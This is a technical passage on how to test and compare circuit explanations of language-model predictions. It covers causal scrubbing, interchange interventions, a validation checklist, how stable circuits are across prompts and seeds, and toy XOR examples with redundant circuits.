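Redwood Research scored hypotheses by how much of the model's loss they recovered, where 100% is the full model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. For a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, a partial description of its attention heads recovered 88%, but a more detailed one recovered 72%. A simple account of induction recovered only 35%. A revised account, which let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and use some additional paths, recovered 86%.

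It is unclear what counts as a good score. In a later comment, one of the post's authors said they were confused about what the percentages mean, and they now think that faithful explanations of realistic models are out of reach. However, another commenter reported that an explanation of how a toy model does modular arithmetic held up well.

Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the data, such as "female" and "royal", the test can't show which one a component represents. A hypothesis that ignores components working against the right answer can score too well, because scrambling them makes the right answer more likely. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis until such omissions show up.

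Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. They only mean-ablated the irrelevant nodes, which is a weaker test than replacing their activity with activity from random texts. Causal scrubbing also requires any two values that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable. They tested this by allowing each node only two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

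They also tested a single claim of this kind, that a query in the string-closing circuit is constant. Fixing the query at one value on all training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, so the claim is a good approximation but not exactly true.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention swaps in activity that should change the output in a particular way. If a component carries gender, inserting its activity from "The prince lost" into the run on "The princess lost" should change the model's prediction from "her" to "his". Causal scrubbing doesn't make this swap, because it only exchanges activity that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Geiger (2025) describes both methods, along with circuit analysis, in a common theory of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simpler causal model correctly describes a more complex one.

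For one prediction, the two tests complement each other. A component that responds only to the exact word "princess" might pass the swap with "prince" but fail the swap with "lady". A component the model ignores would fail the swap with "prince", even though it would pass the one with "lady".

### A checklist for one prediction

The following order puts quick tests on the original prompt before those that need new prompts:

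1. Run the circuit with different replacement values from those in the search. If the prediction fails, check which missing component accounts for it. The circuit may answer a narrower question, or it may depend on one particular replacement.
2. Compare the circuit with 100 random circuits of the same size, built from complete paths. If it beats fewer than 96, its size alone may explain its score.
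3. Repeat the search for a token that makes no sense in the context. If this gives a circuit of similar size and loss, the search can fit almost any target, and the low loss of the original circuit means little.
4. Restore the removed components partially, first at random and then with an adversary. If the prediction fails, the circuit probably lacks components that keep the rest of the model in check, although a strong enough adversary can break a sound circuit too.
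5. Compare each component's activity and attention pattern in the circuit with those in the full model. If they differ clearly, the component does a different job in the model.
6. Remove the circuit from the full model. If the prediction survives, remove the circuit again with everything else held at its original values. If the prediction fails only this time, the explanation has to include the backups. If it survives both times, the circuit contributes little to it directly.
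7. Remove random circuits of the same size from the full model. If this does as much damage, the result of step 6 says nothing specific about the circuit.
8. Swap in activity from prompts that share the supposedly relevant fact and from prompts that change it. If the output doesn't respond as expected, the description of the component is wrong or incomplete, even if the component belongs in the circuit.
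9. Find a new prompt on which a rival explanation predicts a different output, and run both the full model and the circuit on it. If the model contradicts the explanation, the explanation is wrong or applies only to the original prompt. If only the circuit gives the unexpected output, the search has found a rule that the model doesn't use.

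## How much the circuit changes with prompt, data and random seed

Even if a circuit for "The princess lost" passes all of these tests, a new search with another random seed or a slightly different sentence might find a different circuit. This could be because the search is noisy, the model contains several sets of components that are each enough for the prediction, or the model uses different mechanisms for the two sentences.

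Studies usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, the index is 50 / 150 = 0.33. Larger random circuits have a higher expected index. If two random circuits each contain a fraction p of the model's edges, their expected index is about p / (2 − p), which is 0.18 for circuits with 31% of the edges and 0.014 for circuits with 2.8%.

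### New prompts from the same task

Some of the variation in circuits exists before any search begins, because an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ablated each edge in GPT-2 small separately on each prompt to measure its exact effect. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with plain gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

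They then repeated the whole search on 100 datasets made by resampling the original prompts with replacement. The circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. The average was 0.790 with newly generated datasets, so resampling may overstate the instability.

Changing the scoring method had larger effects. On indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one method's circuit had an index of only 0.071 with the median circuit. But the circuits in this comparison had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. There is little reason to expect circuits that fail this often to resemble each other, so the differences between them are not evidence that the model has several working mechanisms.

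Wu and colleagues trace part of the noise to integrated gradients, which multiply a component's total change in activity by its average slope. Their method, CEAP, instead uses a quantity called conductance:

score = Σ (change in activity during a step × slope during that step), summed over all steps

The two scores differ when activity changes unevenly between the counterfactual prompt and the original. Here is an example with two steps:

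| | Change in activity | Slope | True effect | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 4, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 4 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 |
| Component B | 1.5, then 1.5 | 1, then 1 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 |

Integrated gradients rank B first, although A has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always gets this order right when the components' effects add up. They also compared circuits from four sets of 1,000 prompts, on three tasks and four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as those from integrated gradients, or more, and were similarly faithful. Some of the disagreement in earlier work was therefore noise that could have been avoided.

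### New wordings

Circuits still differ between wordings even with better scoring. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied by template in Pythia-160M and in the other two tasks. In one case, patching in a circuit that favored plural verbs on one prompt made the model favor singular verbs on another.

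Méloux and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their circuits had an average index of 0.799 across paraphrases. However, they didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, and each of their circuits averages over a whole dataset. Wu and colleagues' results are more relevant to single-prompt circuits.

Running each circuit on the other wording is a better test of whether the mechanisms differ than measuring overlap, because low overlap doesn't prove that they do. Rai and colleagues ran this test on their 136 pairs of task variants. Failure in both directions is the clearest sign of different mechanisms, and only seven pairs showed it. The median Jaccard index was 0.45 for these pairs, 0.55 for pairs that carried over in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that carried over in both, so overlap barely distinguished the last two groups. The failures could also be gradual.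 In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter on each one, then finding a circuit for each group. Their clustering method, which uses no labels, separated prompts from different tasks. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven failing pairs, and in four of these the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For the remaining pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random, so a cluster is only a first guess at which other prompts a circuit might explain.

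Another method treats differences between paraphrases as noise. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use gradients with respect to the model's weights and need no counterfactual prompt:

1. Write several paraphrases of each prompt and average their gradients. With M paraphrases, the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so 16 paraphrases reduce it to a quarter.
2. Collect the averages for all prompts. For the attention weights and the MLP weights of each layer, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared size.
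3. Score each attention head or MLP matrix by its share of these directions, adjusted for its number of weights. Multiply this by a measure of how well the layer's gradients agree across prompts, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they cancel.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method performed about as well as gradient-based patching or better. The ten heads it ranked highest for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Neither result shows that the ranking stays the same when the wording changes. If the model uses different mechanisms for two wordings, averaging their gradients hides the difference. The method is therefore better suited to finding mechanisms shared across paraphrases than to explaining a single prediction.

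### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task fixed and changes only how common the words are. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the correct continuation is the target. The words come from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. Running ACDC on three separately generated datasets for each of these five conditions, in each of five Pythia models, gave 75 circuits.

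| Model | Edges kept | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Accuracy kept by edges common to all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

The values in the last column are relative to the accuracy of the complete circuits. Circuits from different conditions overlap slightly less than circuits from the same condition. This difference is statistically clear in every model, but it doesn't seem to reflect different computations. When the researchers added the edges found in only one condition to the common ones, the accuracy gain in the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain in the condition where those edges were found.

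The paper's main result is that a shared core, made up of edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in the models above 70M parameters. More exactly, these edges close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all five conditions and the complete circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five are nearly useless on their own, so it matters a great deal whether "shared" means three conditions or all five.

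As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The same tests detected different mechanisms in these models, so they can find a difference when one exists. The main result has limits. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but those found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The masks also covered all positions at once, so the study can't rule out differences between positions.

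### Noise or several sufficient circuits

If noise causes the circuits to differ, more exact scores or longer searches should reduce the differences, and some of the circuits should be clearly worse than others. If the model has several sufficient subsets, different circuits should keep working equally well however careful the search is.

The Pythia results suggest that several different subsets of edges are each sufficient. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches for the same condition. Yet circuits performed about as well on another search's data as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. Removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others, so the subsets can't be complete separate copies of the mechanism, because a remaining copy would have kept working.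 The circuits probably share an indispensable part and differ in edges that can replace one another.

A little redundancy can make circuits look very different. If a prediction needs ten particular edges and one edge from each of ten interchangeable pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally good circuits of 20 edges. Two of them share 15 edges on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.6. Even slight noise can determine which edge of each pair the search keeps, so differences between circuits often come from noise and redundancy together.

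When one circuit contains component A where another contains component B, the researcher can test whether they are interchangeable by replacing A with B in the first circuit. If the loss stays the same, they are interchangeable in that circuit. The researcher then removes A alone, B alone, and both together from the full model. If the prediction fails only when both are missing, the full model can use either.

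### Why the objective doesn't single out one circuit

Even an exhaustive search can end with many equally good circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that always gave the right output. Each of these allowed an average of 535.8 different assignments of logical operations to its neurons.

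This can happen in an even simpler network, which has four hidden neurons and outputs 1 if h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is above 0.5.

| Inputs | h₁ (at least one is 1) | h₂ (both are 1) | h₃ (only the first is 1) | h₄ (only the second is 1) | h₁ − h₂ | h₃ + h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

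With zero ablation, h₁ and h₂ form a perfect circuit that computes "at least one, but not both". The neurons h₃ and h₄ form another, which computes "only the first or only the second". The two circuits use different algorithms but have the same size and accuracy, so they score the same for every value of λ. Even more circuits work when only a single input has to be explained. For the input (0, 1), either h₁ or h₄ alone is enough.

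Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons. The number fell when they trained one network on up to four functions at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Their circuit test checks only outputs. Both pairs in the example would fail the completeness test from the first section, since the network still works after either pair is removed. A complete explanation has to mention all four neurons. One pair is enough to predict the network's output, but disabling the behavior requires disabling both pairs.

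A circuit can also get a better faithfulness score than the known correct one despite being worse. Geng and colleagues took models with known circuits and swapped some of each circuit's components for others without changing its size. They then compared the known circuits with the altered ones. In one model, the worse circuit got a better KL score under zero ablation in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit. When ablation replaced activations with ones from other prompts instead of zeros, the worse circuit scored better in only 1% of comparisons.

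### Combining explanations of single predictions

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain a whole model by merging explanations of single predictions. They argue that this requires circuits that survive adversarial ablation, and they illustrate why with a decomposition that explains nothing. It has a component for each text that reproduces the model's output on that text and counts as important only there. Each prediction then has a perfect one-component circuit, as long as everything else is removed. These circuits amount to a lookup table, and merging two of them would generally ruin both predictions.

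We can test the argument on the XOR network. The table lists the smallest circuit for each input when the other neurons are zero, and when an adversary can set each of their masks to any value from 0 to 1.

| Inputs | Output | Others at zero | Others set by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | no neurons | no neurons |
| 0, 1 | 1 | h₁ or h₄ | h₁ or h₄ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | h₁ or h₃ | h₁ or h₃ |
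| 1, 1 | 0 | no neurons | h₂ |

The circuits in each column can be merged in four ways. In the column with the other components set to zero, three of the four merged circuits contain h₁ without h₂ and wrongly output 1 when both inputs are 1. In the column with an adversary, all four compute XOR, as they must, because merging is equivalent to one of the mask settings the adversary could have chosen. The four merged circuits still differ, so robustness to an adversary makes explanations compatible but not unique.

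The example also shows that adversarial robustness isn't strictly necessary. The remaining merged circuit in the zero column, made up of h₃ and h₄, computes XOR correctly, but an adversary can break it on the inputs 1 and 1 by turning on h₁ and leaving h₂ off. The circuit only needs to survive the additions that a researcher wants to make. The lookup table doesn't show that an adversary is needed either, since random masks would almost certainly expose it.

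The guarantee is weaker for the language model than in the example. On the princess prompt, the adversary controlled only that prompt's candidate subcomponents, so the search tested any other subcomponents of the prince circuit only with random masks. A direct test would be to merge the two circuits, which share 95 subcomponents and contain 215 between them, and run the merged circuit on both prompts. Even if it worked on both, it might only be a union of unrelated mechanisms, like the circuit that Rai and colleagues found for addition and objects in boxes.

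### Repeats, paraphrases and claims about one prompt

Resampling a dataset of one prompt gives the same prompt again, so repeated runs have to vary the search, for instance its random seed, starting values or counterfactual prompt. Changing the counterfactual can also change what the circuit is meant to explain, so those runs need a separate comparison.

Méloux and colleagues suggest using at least 100 resampled datasets and, tentatively, requiring an average Jaccard index above 0.8 before calling a task circuit stable. For a single prediction, counting how often each component appears across runs is more informative. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of that frequency. If a component appears in eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is about 44% to 97%.

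The components that appear in most runs form a natural core, but the researcher should test this core as a circuit before reporting it. Two interchangeable components may each appear in half the runs, so a majority rule can drop both and lose a step of the computation. If almost every run includes one of the two but few include both, it's better to report "A or B" as part of the core. The test should keep only the core's own edges. In Pythia-1.4B, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that keeping all outgoing edges of the core's components raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points.

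Paraphrases should change one thing at a time. "Yesterday the princess lost" adds a word, "The princess misplaced" changes the verb, and "The duchess lost" changes the noun. For each paraphrase, the researcher can run the original circuit on it, then search for a new circuit and run that on the original prompt. If both circuits work on both prompts, they don't necessarily reflect different mechanisms, even if their components differ. If each fails on the other prompt, the mechanisms may differ, or both circuits may be incomplete. With per-position masks, the researcher has to match components by word rather than by position, because adding "Yesterday" moves "princess" one position to the right. Best-of-N search also uses paraphrases, but reporting only the best circuit doesn't show how much the candidates vary.

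Circuits from different prompts are easier to compare at the same loss than at the same size. Wu and colleagues found that when the counterfactual changes the model's output only slightly, the edge scores are spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. Normalized scores exaggerate these differences. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges scored 0.27 away from the ideal value, while a larger circuit scored about 80 away. Circuits with low loss on the original prompt can still fail on new prompts, as did many of the 77 "him" and "her" circuits that met their target loss.

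A claim about a circuit for one prompt should say how consistently its components appear across runs and whether it works on paraphrases. With invented numbers, it might read: "On 'The princess lost', mean-ablating everything except these 40 components changes the probability of 'her' by at most five percentage points. Of the 40, 25 appeared in at least nine of ten runs, and the circuit also worked on four of six paraphrases." Calling it "the circuit for 'her'" would imply that there is only one, and calling it "the model's gender circuit" would extend the claim to untested prompts.
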